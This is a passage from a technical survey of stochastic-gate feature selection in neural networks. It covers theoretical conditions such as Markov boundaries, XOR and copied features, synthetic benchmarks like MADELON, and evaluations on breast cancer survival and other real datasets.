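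The penalty λ can also be read as a threshold on mutual information. If the loss is cross-entropy and the predictor is the best possible one, dropping feature i raises the loss by exactly I(Xᵢ; Y | X₍all but i₎), the quantity in the first condition. That condition only requires the quantity to be positive, but a gate stays open only if the quantity exceeds λ, so a feature can belong to S* and still have its gate closed. A real network has a higher loss than the ideal predictor, by an amount that can differ from mask to mask, so Yamada and colleagues claim only that minimising the loss approximately maximises the mutual information.

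### Features that matter only together

XOR meets both conditions, since each input is worth 1 bit, or 0.69 in cross-entropy, once the other is known. With on-off gates and a predictor that has already learned the function, the objective is

0.69(1 − π₁π₂) + λ(π₁ + π₂).

Keeping both inputs gives a total objective of 2λ and keeping neither gives 0.69, so the best mask keeps both only if λ is below 0.35. At λ = 0.4, closing either gate alone would raise the loss by 0.69, well above the 0.4 penalty it removes, but closing both lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.69. That closing a feature's gate alone would raise the loss by at least λ is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the feature to be in the best mask.

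Gradient descent can also fail to find the best mask. The slope of the objective with respect to π₁ is λ − 0.69π₂, so the first gate opens only if the second is open often enough. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is π₂ = 0.14, and gates that start at 0.5 both open. If the label instead depends on whether an odd number of five inputs equal 1, opening a gate lowers the loss only when the other four are open too. With every probability at 0.5, the expected reduction is 0.69 × 0.5⁴ = 0.043. The mask with all five inputs is best for any λ below 0.139, but training from there closes the gates if λ is above 0.043. Starting with higher probabilities helps, since at 0.84 the reduction is about 0.35.

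### Copies, and what a closed gate means

The first condition fails when a useful measurement has an exact copy. Suppose either copy alone lowers the loss from 1 to 0, and λ is 0.1. Keeping either one gives an objective of 0.1, so two masks tie. Independent gates cannot be set to open exactly one copy at random. If each is open half the time, both are closed in a quarter of draws, and the average objective is 0.35.

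Training keeps only one of the two copies, and which one is a matter of chance. The objective here is (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) + λ(π₁ + π₂), so opening either gate further lowers the objective until the other gate's probability passes 0.9. If the gates start with equal probabilities, they open together up to that level, where any small difference between them leads one to open fully and the other to close. With five useful features and a copy of each, 32 masks are equally good.

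*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) explains the contrast with XOR by dividing information into three kinds: information from one feature only, information available from several features separately, and information that appears only when features are combined. The first condition of Yamada and colleagues detects information that is unique to a feature or that comes from combining it with others, as all the information in XOR does. It misses information that the remaining features already supply, which is all the information in copied features.

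*On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017) uses Markov boundaries to show exactly when such ties can arise. A Markov boundary is a set of features that carries all the available information about the label and would lose some of it if any one feature were removed. A label can have several Markov boundaries. A feature belongs to all of them if and only if it adds information given all the other features. The Markov boundary is unique if and only if the features that meet this condition together carry all the available information. The two conditions of Yamada and colleagues therefore amount to assuming that the label has only one Markov boundary.

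How often that holds depends on the data. *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints* (2017) cites a sufficient condition, that every combination of feature values has a positive probability. Exact copies of a feature violate this condition because their values never differ. Proportions of a whole, which must sum to one, also violate it. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) gives an example in which the label depends on the sum of two proportions. If there are four proportions, the other two determine that sum equally well, and the L0 penalty is the same for either pair.

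Near-copies of a feature satisfy the conditions but cause much the same problem. If x₁ and x₂ in the regression example have a correlation of 0.99, dropping x₂ increases the error by 0.005. In a sample of 100, chance alone can make an irrelevant input reduce the error by more than that. Wang and Wang mention breast cancer studies in which several different sets of genes predict survival almost equally well.

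They also prove that no numerical score can fully resolve such ties. The score would have to be computable from the data distribution, positive for a feature inside a unique Markov boundary, zero for one outside it, and continuous as the distribution changes. If random noise replaces one copy in one example per million, the Markov boundary becomes unique and includes the other copy but not the corrupted one. Corrupting the other copy instead has the opposite result. Each copy's original score would therefore have to be close to both a positive number and zero. Their theorem concerns measures of causal influence, but the argument applies equally to a gate value read as a measure of importance.

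Because of this, a closed gate does not show that its feature is unrelated to the label. The feature may instead lower the loss by less than λ, or duplicate something the mask keeps. *Random Subspace with Trees* distinguishes between finding all the relevant features and finding a smallest adequate set. An L0 penalty favors a smallest adequate set, so a biologist who wants every gene connected with a disease could miss some by ignoring those with closed gates.

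A mask can also keep a feature that carries no information about the label by itself. In an example from *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search* (2017), x₁ equals the label, x₂ is pure noise and x₃ = x₁ + x₂. The best mask keeps only x₁, but x₂ and x₃ together also determine the label, because x₃ − x₂ = x₁. If training reaches that pair, closing either gate raises the loss and opening the gate for x₁ only adds to the penalty, so no change to a single gate improves the objective.

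To detect multiple boundaries, Wang and Wang find one boundary, remove each of its members from the data in turn, and search again. If the new set makes the whole original set redundant, the boundary is not unique. The same check with gates would take one further training run for each kept feature. If a previously closed gate opens after a feature is removed, and accuracy does not fall, its feature is a substitute for the removed one.

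### Recovering the right features in linear models

Even when only one set of features is correct, training has to find it from limited data. *Support recovery with Projected Stochastic Gates* (Jana, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for Gaussian gates in linear regression. The true model is y = Xβ* + noise, with N examples and D features. The goal is to recover the support, the K features with nonzero coefficients in β*.

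Their algorithm, Projected-STG, makes use of the fact that linear regression has an exact solution. Instead of moving the weights a small step at a time, it computes the best weights for the current gate distribution:

θ = (XᵀX ⊙ E[zzᵀ])⁻¹(Xᵀy ⊙ E[z]).

When every gate is fully open and has no noise, this solution is ordinary least squares. With a single feature of variance 1 and y = x, the solution reduces to E[z]/E[z²]. For a gate with μ = σ = 0.5 this is 1.32, the best weight in the earlier noisy-gate example. The algorithm estimates the two averages by sampling gates, solves for θ, takes one gradient step on the gate means μ, and repeats. At the end it multiplies the weights by the gates and selects the K coefficients largest in absolute value.

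Jana and colleagues prove that the K largest coefficients identify the true support with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. The theorem needs the following conditions:

- The number of features grows more slowly than the number of examples, so that D/N goes to 0.
- The total price of the true features, Kλ, also goes to 0.
- The features do not approach exact linear dependence, which rules out copies, and their sample covariances settle down as N grows.
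- Every non-zero coefficient exceeds some fixed size. The theorem as printed asks this only of the largest coefficient, but the proof uses it for all of them.

The guarantee allows λ = 0, in which case the gates can open fully and the method becomes ordinary least squares. Under the same conditions, least squares also converges to β*, and its K largest coefficients identify the support. The theorem therefore shows that the gates don't prevent the method from finding the right features when data are plentiful, but not that they help. It also doesn't show that the gates of irrelevant features close, because the user supplies K and the algorithm selects the K largest coefficients.

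It also describes the global minimum of an objective that has more than one local minimum, and Jana and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm reaches the global one. Their analysis excludes cases with more features than examples, which are where feature selection is most useful and which include MADELON. The bound in their proof is also loose. For 64 independent features, coefficients of ±1 and noise of variance 1, it requires about 20,000 examples to guarantee a 90 percent chance of success, even without the penalty's contribution. Their simulations with 64 features use around 100 examples or fewer.

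Yin and colleagues analyse the path of training and allow more features than examples. They show that with a suitable λ, each step raises the probabilities of the true features and lowers the rest, and that coming within ε of the right answer takes on the order of 1/ε steps. The expected number of open gates at the start has to be well below the number of examples. For example, if 500 gates each start with a 0.5 probability of being open, 250 are open on average, so 200 examples would not be enough.

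That result assumes independent, normally distributed inputs, gates that are randomly either on or off, and a new least-squares fit for every sampled mask. It also describes the gradient averaged over all possible datasets, while a training run has only one dataset.

### Nonlinear models

The mutual-information result of Yamada and colleagues covers nonlinear functions, but it concerns only the best possible mask and does not guarantee that training will find it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* that strong guarantees are hard to obtain for any selector trained by gradient descent, because the objective has many local minima. They knew of no earlier method with a guarantee for general nonlinear functions, and their own method uses neither gates nor gradient descent.

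Their method estimates the average curvature of the unknown function from the data. For independent standard normal inputs, it builds a matrix whose entry for features j and k is the average of y·xⱼxₖ, or of y(xⱼ² − 1) on the diagonal. By Stein's formula, this matrix equals the function's average matrix of second derivatives, so the rows of irrelevant features are zero apart from sampling error. The method computes the matrix's leading eigenvectors and keeps the features with large entries in them.

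For y = x₁x₂, a smooth relative of XOR, the entry for the pair is 1 and every other entry is 0. The method finds both inputs even though neither is correlated with y. The basic version needs on the order of p² examples, where p is the number of features. If the inputs are normally distributed, a version that first screens the features needs on the order of s log p, where s is the number of relevant features. For 5 relevant features out of 500, p² is 250,000 and s log p is about 31, but both figures leave out constant factors that could be large.

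The guarantee for neural networks requires the average curvature to be nonzero in every direction the function depends on. A linear function has no curvature, so for y = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ the matrix of average curvature is zero and the method in this form finds neither input. Unlike gates, the method also requires the distribution of the inputs to be known or estimated.

Theory on gates trained by gradient descent has so far made more progress on the objective than on which features are selected. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) uses gates without noise, writing each weight, or group of weights, as a product of D factors and putting an ordinary squared penalty on every factor. With two factors a and b, the penalty (a² + b²)/2 is never less than |ab| and equals it when the factors have the same size, so minimising it amounts to an L1 penalty on the weight w = ab. With D factors, the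 penalty on a single weight becomes |w|^(2/D), which approaches an L0 count as D grows.

The paper proves that the local minima of the smooth objective match those of the sparse one, so the gates introduce no false solutions. The argument does not require a linear predictor, because the loss depends only on the product of the factors. But the sparse objective can have many local minima in a neural network, and the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches one that keeps the right features.

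## Experiments in which the relevant features are known

With real data, nobody knows exactly which inputs the label depends on, so researchers usually judge a mask by how accurately a network predicts from the features it keeps. Accuracy is a weak check because very different masks can lead to equally good predictions. In a synthetic dataset, the experimenter writes the rule that produces the label and adds inputs the rule doesn't use, so they know which features are relevant and can count a mask's mistakes.

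Recall is the share of relevant features that a mask keeps, and precision is the share of kept features that are relevant. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). For example, a mask for MADELON that keeps four of the five relevant inputs and four noise inputs has a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.62. A mask that keeps all 500 inputs has perfect recall but an F1 score of only 0.02.

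These scores measure relevance to the label, not what a particular trained network relies on.

### Linear regression

The simplest test in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* is the linear regression from the "second chance" example. It has 64 independent, normally distributed inputs, 10 of them relevant, so there are about 150 billion possible sets of 10. Yamada and colleagues compared how well Gaussian gates, hard concrete gates, the lasso and a noise-free version of the Gaussian gate recovered the relevant features. They varied the number of examples from 10 to 250 and ran 200 simulations at each size.

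The lasso needed the most examples for perfect recovery. The noise-free gates needed fewer, and the two noisy gates needed fewer still. Results varied less with Gaussian gates than with hard concrete gates. The noise-free version has the same penalty as the Gaussian gate, so the gap between them is good evidence that noise helps on this problem.

The comparison with the lasso is less even. Yamada and colleagues set the lasso's penalty with a theoretical formula that uses the true noise level and the true number of relevant features. For the gates, they multiplied the same formula by a constant between 0.1 and 10, which they chose by cross-validation, so only the gates' penalty was tuned to the data. Cross-validation might not have helped the lasso, though, because the penalty that gives the best predictions often selects irrelevant features as well.

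Jana and colleagues, who include Yamada, ran a similar test of their Projected-STG algorithm. They again used 64 inputs, 10 of them relevant, with coefficients of 1 or −1. A run counted as a success only if it identified exactly the right 10 features. This standard is strict because a method that finds each feature with probability 0.95, independently of the others, would find all 10 in only about 60 percent of runs.

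Across 100 simulations with up to 100 examples, Projected-STG needed fewer examples than the lasso and several other classical methods. These included SCAD, a penalty that avoids shrinking large coefficients, and orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time. The advantage was clearest when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 rather than 0.5. Even at the higher noise level, the relevant features explain 91 percent of the variance in y, so neither setting tests a weak signal.

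Jana and colleagues also fixed the number of examples at 40 and varied the number of relevant features from 1 to 25. Projected-STG gained most over the other methods when many features were relevant. Their theorem does not cover this experiment, which has fewer examples than inputs. They gave every method the true number of features to keep, so the comparison tests only how well the methods rank features.

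### MADELON and the Friedman function

For nonlinear problems with more inputs than examples, Yamada and colleagues used MADELON and a modified version of the Friedman function, a standard regression test. Like MADELON, the Friedman problem has 5 relevant and 495 irrelevant inputs. Every input is uniform between 0 and 1, and

Y = 10 sin(X₁X₂)² + 20X₃² + 10 sign(X₄X₅ − 0.2) + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. Each dataset had 600 examples, with 450 for training, 50 for choosing the settings and 100 for testing. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

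Gaussian gates had a higher F1 score than any other method on both problems. On the median rank of the five relevant features, they were only about as good as methods based on decision trees, such as random forests. The F1 score is the more demanding measure, because a method can reach the best possible median rank, which is 3, by ranking three relevant features at the top and the other two anywhere.

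In the Friedman function, the term with X₄ and X₅ accounts for about 72 percent of the variance in Y, X₃ for about 26 percent, and the term with X₁ and X₂ for less than 2 percent. A mask that keeps only X₃, X₄ and X₅ would therefore predict nearly as well as the correct mask. If it ranked those three highest, it would have a perfect median rank even though it omits X₁ and X₂, but its F1 score would be 0.75.

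Gates therefore seem to have less of an advantage in ranking features than in choosing how many to keep. A random forest gives most inputs some importance, so the user has to choose a threshold. Yamada and colleagues tuned such thresholds on the validation set, but its 50 examples are too few to choose a threshold reliably. At 90 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which can easily exceed the difference in accuracy between keeping five features and keeping seven. The same problem affects the choice of λ for the gates.

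### XOR with irrelevant inputs

XOR is a harder test of whether a method can find features that matter only together. The two relevant inputs and all the irrelevant ones are fair coin flips. In *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* (2013), greedy forward selection, which starts with no features and adds them one by one, completely failed to find the two relevant features among 100.

With the usual initialization of Gaussian stochastic gates, both relevant inputs reach the network together in about 71 percent of draws, so the network can learn their interaction before the penalty closes the other gates.

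Yamada and colleagues generated 1,500 examples, trained on 405 of them and varied the number of irrelevant inputs. Over 20 repetitions, only the two gate designs and the tree-based methods reached the best possible median rank of 1.5, which requires the two relevant features to rank first and second. The rankings from Gaussian gates were the most stable.

They also divided the total weight on the two relevant inputs by the total weight on all inputs. When the weights are 0 or 1, this ratio is the precision, although they describe it as a recall measure. A mask that kept only one of the two relevant inputs would have a perfect ratio of 1, even though that input alone gives no information about the label. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy and the ranks.

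Finding the relevant inputs in an XOR problem does not always require noisy gates. Suwa and colleagues tested their noise-free input weights on 500 examples with 50 inputs, 2 of them relevant. The relevant inputs received the two largest weights in every fold, whether the weights were trained jointly with the network or on a frozen one. The attribution methods they used for comparison also found both inputs every time. The network is probably less likely to select irrelevant inputs when there are 48 of them than when there are several hundred.

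Yamada and colleagues also tested a second low-dimensional problem in which only two inputs are relevant. Plotted against each other, these inputs form two interlocking half-circles, one for each class. Every method ranked the two inputs highest, but only Gaussian gates and random forests kept nearly perfect accuracy across a wide range of numbers of added noise inputs. A model can rank the inputs correctly and still predict poorly if it uses many of the irrelevant ones.

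### Correlated inputs

The planted problems so far have either independent inputs or relevant inputs that no other input can replace. Yamada and colleagues also repeated their linear regression in 100 simulations with correlated inputs. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3, inputs two places apart had a correlation of 0.09, and so on. Gaussian gates again needed fewer examples to recover the relevant features than hard concrete gates, the noise-free version or the lasso.

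These correlations are mild. The other inputs explain only about 17 percent of a typical input's variance, so dropping a relevant feature still raises the error about 83 percent as much as it would with independent inputs. If neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the others would explain about 90 percent. Jana and colleagues used the same mild correlations and found that Projected-STG needed more examples than with independent inputs, but that it beat every other method when the noise was strong.

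A variant of MADELON has much more closely related inputs, with the 5 original relevant inputs, 15 random linear combinations of them and 480 noise inputs. Yamada and colleagues added noise to every feature, flipped 1 percent of the labels and used 1,500 examples. They varied λ from 0.01 to 10. The gates kept only relevant features over a wide range of values, and consistently kept five features over a wide range too. Accuracy peaked at five features and was higher than for a random forest or the lasso.

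The gates selected the right number of features, but not necessarily the five originals. If the combinations had no added noise, almost any 5 of the 20 related inputs would determine the rest, so up to 15,504 sets would contain the same information. With noise, these sets would no longer be exactly equivalent, and a sixth input might be useful because each input would provide a separate noisy measurement. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the precision score counts a linear combination as relevant. If it does, a mask made up entirely of combinations could also have perfect precision.

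Some methods avoid choosing among related inputs by gating them together. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) puts Gaussian gates on groups of features and learns the groups during training, without labels. It favours groups of features that are close neighbours in a similarity graph. If a group contains several copies of one measurement, its gate keeps or removes them all. When the gate keeps them, the user learns that the measurement matters and which inputs record it, but the selected features are no longer the smallest adequate set.

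Another option is correlated gates, which keep a separate gate for each feature but penalize differences between related features' probabilities of being open. For on-off gates with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the extra penalty can be α(π₁ − π₂)². In the earlier example of two exact copies with λ at 0.1, the best mask kept one copy, for a total of 0.1. With the extra penalty and α above 0.25, the best solution opens each gate with probability 0.9, for a total of 0.19. Both copies then have the same chance of being selected, but the objective no longer has its minimum at a single fixed mask.

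### Stability and the heavy-tail explanation

To test their claim that Gaussian gates select features more consistently, Yamada and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The networks were identical except that one had Gaussian gates on its 784 input pixels and the other had hard concrete gates. They tuned each network's penalty weight so that it kept about 6 pixels, and trained each network from 20 random initialisations.

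The Gaussian gates selected pixels much more consistently from run to run. The number of pixels they kept had a variance of 1, compared with 3.8 for the hard concrete gates. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, a ratio this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons. Average test accuracy was similar, at 92.4 percent for the Gaussian gates and 91.7 percent for the hard concrete gates.

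In this experiment, however, the relevant pixels are not known. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and the similar accuracies suggest that several sets of about six pixels work almost equally well. The Gaussian gates may simply have been more consistent in choosing among them. A method that always kept the same six useless pixels would also be perfectly stable. Because only the initialisation changed, the result does not show how much the selection would vary with a different sample of images.

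Yamada and colleagues attribute the difference to the heavier tails of logistic noise and argue that these tails also slow training. Jana and colleagues later gave the same explanation more cautiously, writing that the lower variance is "usually attributed" to the lighter tail.

Clipping limits the effect of the noise's tails, because an extreme draw produces a gate of exactly 0 or 1 whether the noise is logistic or Gaussian. With their standard settings, half-open gates have a variance of 0.148 for the hard concrete gate and 0.129 for the Gaussian gate, a difference of about 15 percent. The tails have a larger effect on nearly closed gates, which logistic noise reopens more often than Gaussian noise does.

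The gates in this comparison also differ in more than their tails. Yamada and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 for feature selection, but for the hard concrete gate they used the settings that Louizos and colleagues had chosen for pruning. Tuning the penalty weights separately, as they did, does not correct for differences in how the two gates respond to training.

One such difference is that, at the same learning rate, the prediction loss initially moves a half-open hard concrete gate towards fully open about 15 times more slowly than a Gaussian gate. The hard concrete gate responds about a third as strongly to its parameter, with an average slope of 0.22 instead of 0.68. Its parameter must also rise about five times as much, since log α has to increase by 2.40 and μ by only 0.5. The penalty on its own also takes about 15 times as many steps to close a hard concrete gate as a Gaussian gate.

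For MNIST, Yamada and colleagues list the same learning rate (0.1) and training length (250 epochs) for both gate designs. The hard concrete gates may therefore have been further from converging when training stopped, which could also make their selections vary. The paper also reports that Gaussian gates converged faster on the half-circles, XOR and MADELON. A difference in effective learning rate could explain this even if the noise in both designs had equally light tails.

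The evidence therefore favours the Gaussian gate as configured, but it does not show that the heavy tail caused the difference. A cleaner test would keep the formula z = min(1, max(0, μ + ε)), compare normal noise with logistic noise of the same standard deviation, and tune the learning rate separately for each.

### Independent comparisons

Yamada and colleagues proposed the Gaussian gate and also ran most of these tests, so comparisons by other groups are especially informative. Several independent benchmarks with planted features include related methods but neither gate design.

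Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, comparing 20 methods on five synthetic problems with 1,000 examples each. Four of the problems have two to six relevant inputs, which determine the label by whether a point lies on a ring, by an XOR rule, or by a combination of rules. They added noise inputs, bringing the total to as many as 2,048, and measured how many relevant inputs each method ranked at the top.

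The best performers included TreeShap, an attribution method for tree models; mRMR, which selects informative features that overlap little with one another; and LassoNet, a neural network with an L1-based penalty. Passemiers and colleagues conclude that neural methods in general are "still far from being reliable" when a few interacting features are hidden among many irrelevant ones, although LassoNet's success shows that not every neural method has this problem.

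The benchmark by Passemiers and colleagues includes some methods similar to stochastic gates. FSNet and the Concrete Autoencoder use random noise to choose inputs, but they fill a fixed number of slots instead of penalising each open gate. CancelOut gives each input a noise-free weight, which one version passes through a sigmoid. In that version, an L1 penalty would pull the weight towards 0, where the sigmoid equals 0.5, leaving the input half open. Passemiers and colleagues therefore penalised the sum of the weights, which pushes the sigmoid towards 0.

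Passemiers and colleagues' conclusion is harder to apply to stochastic gates because the training lengths differ. They trained CancelOut for 300 passes through the data, while Yamada and colleagues trained their gates on XOR for 20,000. The longer training may partly explain the gates' success, but it is also a practical drawback.

In 2025, Du and colleagues tested other kinds of selectors, comparing their curvature-based method with LassoNet, the lasso and another neural selector on five nonlinear problems, each with five relevant features. They varied the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 while keeping 200 inputs, and the number of inputs from 200 to 1,000 while keeping 2,000 examples. This design can separate a method's need for data from its sensitivity to irrelevant inputs, and would suit a comparison of gates.

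The synthetic problem from 2026, with 30 relevant features out of 100, offers some evidence on whether selection needs noise to be stable. When Suwa and colleagues trained their noise-free layer jointly with the network, its 30 largest weights belonged to the same features in every fold. When they trained it on a frozen network, the average Jaccard index between folds (the overlap of two sets divided by their union) was 0.76, or about 26 shared features out of 30. The other attribution methods scored between 0.86 and 0.98.

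Results for frozen models varied by model. When Suwa and colleagues attached the layer to TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for small tables of data, about 97 percent of its top 30 features were relevant, compared with 91 percent for the ordinary frozen network. Kernel SHAP, an attribution method, also scored about 97 percent on TabPFN. This problem, with 3,000 examples and 100 inputs, was also much easier than MADELON, so noise could still matter when data are scarce.

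Gaussian gates did poorly in a direct comparison in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* (Jia and Rinard, 2023). The paper's alternative, BinMask, keeps a learned score for each input and opens the gate when the score is at least zero. The gate is always exactly 0 or 1 and has no noise, and straight-through gradients update the score. BinMask had the best average accuracy on five of six benchmarks, most of which used real data.

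Jia and Rinard also checked whether the masks had converged, which they defined as having no more than 20 percent of values between 0.15 and 0.85. Only 8.86 percent of the Gaussian gates' masks converged, compared with 75 percent of BinMask's. In the synthetic experiments of Yamada and colleagues, by contrast, the noise-free gate values converged to 0 or 1. Jia and Rinard blame the partly open gates used during training, because the final selection treats each feature as either present or absent.

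The settings may explain part of the gap. Jia and Rinard used the default settings for the Gaussian gates except for the penalty weight, which they tuned, starting from the default of 0.1. Because the implementation averages the penalty over the inputs, a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.00016 per gate on Isolet, a speech dataset with 617 inputs. At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty alone would take about 46,000 updates to close the gate on a useless input.

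Jia and Rinard trained their Isolet classifiers for 100 passes, or roughly 5,000 updates. If the gates were trained on the same schedule, most did not have time to close. BinMask also had one adjustment for feature selection, a lower starting score that made it easier for gates to close before the network overfitted. The result is better evidence against the Gaussian gate's default settings than against its design, although many users will start from those defaults.

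Jia and Rinard also used Dexter, a text classification problem from the same 2003 challenge as MADELON. The organisers deliberately made some of its inputs uninformative, so Jia and Rinard could have tested whether each method rejects them. They trained a new network on each method's selected features and compared accuracies, but did not report how many of the uninformative inputs each method kept.

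## Gates trained with a predictor on real data

To judge a mask learned from real data, researchers measure how accurately the model predicts new examples with a given number of features, and they compare the kept features with what specialists already know.

High accuracy with few features shows only that those features are enough for that predictor. Agreement between the selected features and outside knowledge is more direct evidence about the features. But specialists can think of a reason why almost any gene might matter, so agreement is convincing only if they named the expected features in advance and a random mask would probably miss them.

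### Breast cancer survival with two variables

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* includes a test on METABRIC, a collection of gene measurements and clinical records from 1,980 breast cancer patients. About 58 percent of them died of the disease. For the others, the records show only that they had not died of it by a certain time.

The Cox model, the standard tool for survival data, gives each patient a risk score. A patient's death rate at any time is a baseline rate, the same for everyone, multiplied by the exponential of that score. DeepSurv, an earlier method, computes the score with a neural network. Yamada and colleagues put gates on DeepSurv's inputs.

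They compared models by the concordance index, the share of usable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, so a perfect model scores 1. Suppose patient A died after 30 months, patient B died after 80, and patient C left the study alive after 50. A died first, so the pairs A-B and A-C are usable. The pair B-C is not, because C may have died before or after B. A model that gives A a higher risk than B but a lower risk than C gets one of the two usable pairs right and scores 0.5, which is also the average score for guessing.

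The network with Gaussian gates scored 0.633 and kept 2 of 221 variables. Using all 221 variables, DeepSurv without gates scored 0.612 and a random survival forest scored 0.626. The network with hard concrete gates scored 0.615 with an average of 14 variables, and a Cox model with a lasso penalty scored 0.580 with 44.

The gated network orders 21 more pairs correctly in every 1,000 than the ungated network. The scores for the Gaussian gates and the forest differ by only 0.007, and each varied by about 0.005 across five random splits. With 394 patients in each test set, the standard error of a single score is roughly 0.02, although differences between models tested on the same patients vary less. The result is good evidence that two variables predict about as well as 221 here, and weaker evidence that they predict better.

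The ungated network probably scored lower because it overfitted, since two variables can't contain more information than a set of 221 that includes them. Its training data had 1,260 patients, of whom about 730 died, or roughly three deaths per variable. With more patients, some of the other 219 variables might help. The scores are also low in absolute terms, as the two variables are enough to match other models that put more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

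The choice of variables made a small mask more likely. From METABRIC's 24,368 genes, Yamada and colleagues used 16 from Oncotype DX, a test that helps doctors choose treatments, and 200 randomly chosen genes that they presumed irrelevant. They added five clinical variables, such as age at diagnosis and whether the patient had chemotherapy. Before training, they therefore had a list of 21 variables they expected to matter. Two variables picked at random would both come from that list less than 1 percent of the time, so comparing the gates' selections with the list could have been a strong test. The gates kept two variables in each of the five splits, but the paper does not name them or establish that they were the same two each time.

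Even a mask that included both variables from the list would give little information about the other 19, because genes that rise and fall together can replace one another. An open gate also would not show that a variable causes the outcome. Doctors may give chemotherapy to patients with more dangerous tumours, so the chemotherapy variable could predict early death even if the treatment prolongs life.

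### GRAFT and the test with added noise

Eight years later, Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao used the same Gaussian gate in *GRAFT*. Their model multiplies each patient's variables by the same mask, passes the result through a small network, adds the network's output to the gated variables, and takes a weighted sum as the score. The score is therefore a linear function of the gated variables plus a nonlinear correction.

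GRAFT learns to rank patients by survival time. Its loss is the negative of a smoothed rank correlation between its scores and the survival times, plus a penalty of 0.01 for each open gate, so a feature has to raise the correlation by roughly 0.01 to keep its gate open. For a patient whose survival time is unknown, the method gathers similar patients until 10 of them have known times, estimates a survival curve from the group, and draws plausible times from that curve. After training, a one-variable Cox model converts the scores into survival probabilities.

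GRAFT had the highest concordance index on five of six public datasets, which ranged from 1,151 to 8,873 people. Its margin over the next best method was small, at most 0.007. On its version of METABRIC, with 1,904 patients, it scored 0.646, compared with 0.643 for a random survival forest and 0.633 for an ordinary Cox model. These scores are not comparable with those from 2018 because the patients differ.

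The gates made little difference on the original variables. On GBSG, a German breast cancer dataset, the model scored 0.673 with gates and 0.676 without them. The gates helped when Ashhad and colleagues added ten columns of random noise for every real variable. The score then fell to 0.669 with gates and to 0.618 without them. Without gates, the model did worse than a linear model, which scored 0.631, presumably because a flexible network can fit more of the noise.

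Noise columns added to real data are known to be irrelevant, so Ashhad and colleagues could have checked the feature selection in part by counting how many of those columns' gates closed. They report only the quality of the predictions, not which features were selected or how many. The stable score on GBSG suggests that most of the noise gates closed, but it does not show which of the real variables were kept.

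The Gaussian gates were also compared with two alternatives, noise-free sigmoid gates and on-off gates trained with REINFORCE. In 12 comparisons with added noise, the Gaussian gates had the best concordance index in eight, the REINFORCE gates in three and the sigmoid gates in one. A sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so sigmoid gates always let some noise through.

The exception among the six datasets was a trial with 1,151 HIV patients, only about 92 of whom had a recorded event. GRAFT scored 0.730 there, and an ordinary Cox model scored 0.764. With ten noise columns per variable, GRAFT dropped to 0.573, not far above guessing. Part of the cause may be a step before training, in which GRAFT uses all the variables, including the noise, to choose similar patients. For 92 percent of the patients in this trial, it then trains on survival times from neighbours that are similar mostly by chance,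 and closing a gate later cannot correct those times.

### Accuracy on nine datasets

Yamada and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of kept features for nine classification datasets, which have between 617 and 47,236 features. Four datasets consist of text, three of images, one of speech and one of gene measurements from single blood cells. Gaussian gates clearly outperformed the lasso and a linear support vector classifier, and also did better than hard concrete gates.

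Tree-based methods slightly outperformed the gates over part of the range. Yamada and colleagues reply that a tree method has to train once to rank the features and again on the ones it selects, while gates select and predict in a single run. That advantage holds for one value of the penalty weight λ. To draw a whole curve, they had to train again for each new value, and each run on the blood cells took 8,000 passes through the data.

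*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, which shares two authors with that paper, gives exact figures for smaller training sets. The table shows average test accuracy in percent, with the median number of kept features in brackets. XGBoost is a tree-based method.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lasso | XGBoost | Global Gaussian gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASEHOCK | 379 | 74.5 (34) | 90.4 (45) | 89.2 (20) |
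| RELATHE | 271 | 58.7 (18) | 76.8 (32) | 74.8 (27) |
| PCMAC | 369 | 68.1 (21) | 83.9 (43) | 84.2 (32) |
| PBMC | 721 | 90.3 (31) | 76.6 (64) | 86.3 (19) |
| COLON | 49 | 81.5 (24) | 76.2 (7) | 76.2 (8) |
| TOX-171 | 136 | 87.7 (49) | 67.4 (38) | 67.4 (14) |

XGBoost and the gates were about equally accurate on five of the six datasets, and the gates usually needed fewer features. The lasso was far behind on the first three datasets, which are text collections, but it beat the gates on the other three. Its lead was 20 points on TOX-171, which has only 136 examples and 5,748 features. The advantage of a nonlinear model depends on the data, and a linear model can be the safer choice when examples are few and features are many. The differences on COLON mean little because it has 13 test examples, so one extra error lowers accuracy by almost 8 points.

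### Masks that change with context

In the conditional gates of Sristi and colleagues, a second network takes context variables as input and outputs the gates' means, so younger and older patients, for example, can have different masks. With unlimited data this can't do worse than a global mask, because the second network could output the same means for every context. A weighted version also outputs a multiplier for each feature, which can exceed 1 or be negative.

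In the rotated-digit example, each picture of a 4 or a 9 appears at eight angles, and the angle is the context. Conditional gates reached 98.7 percent accuracy with an average of 247 of the 784 pixels, while global gates reached 98.6 percent with 585. When the network also received the angle as an input, global gates needed only 149 pixels and reached 98.3 percent. Much of the conditional gates' reduction in pixels therefore came from having the angle as an input. Conditional masks have the separate advantage of showing where a 4 and a 9 differ at each angle.

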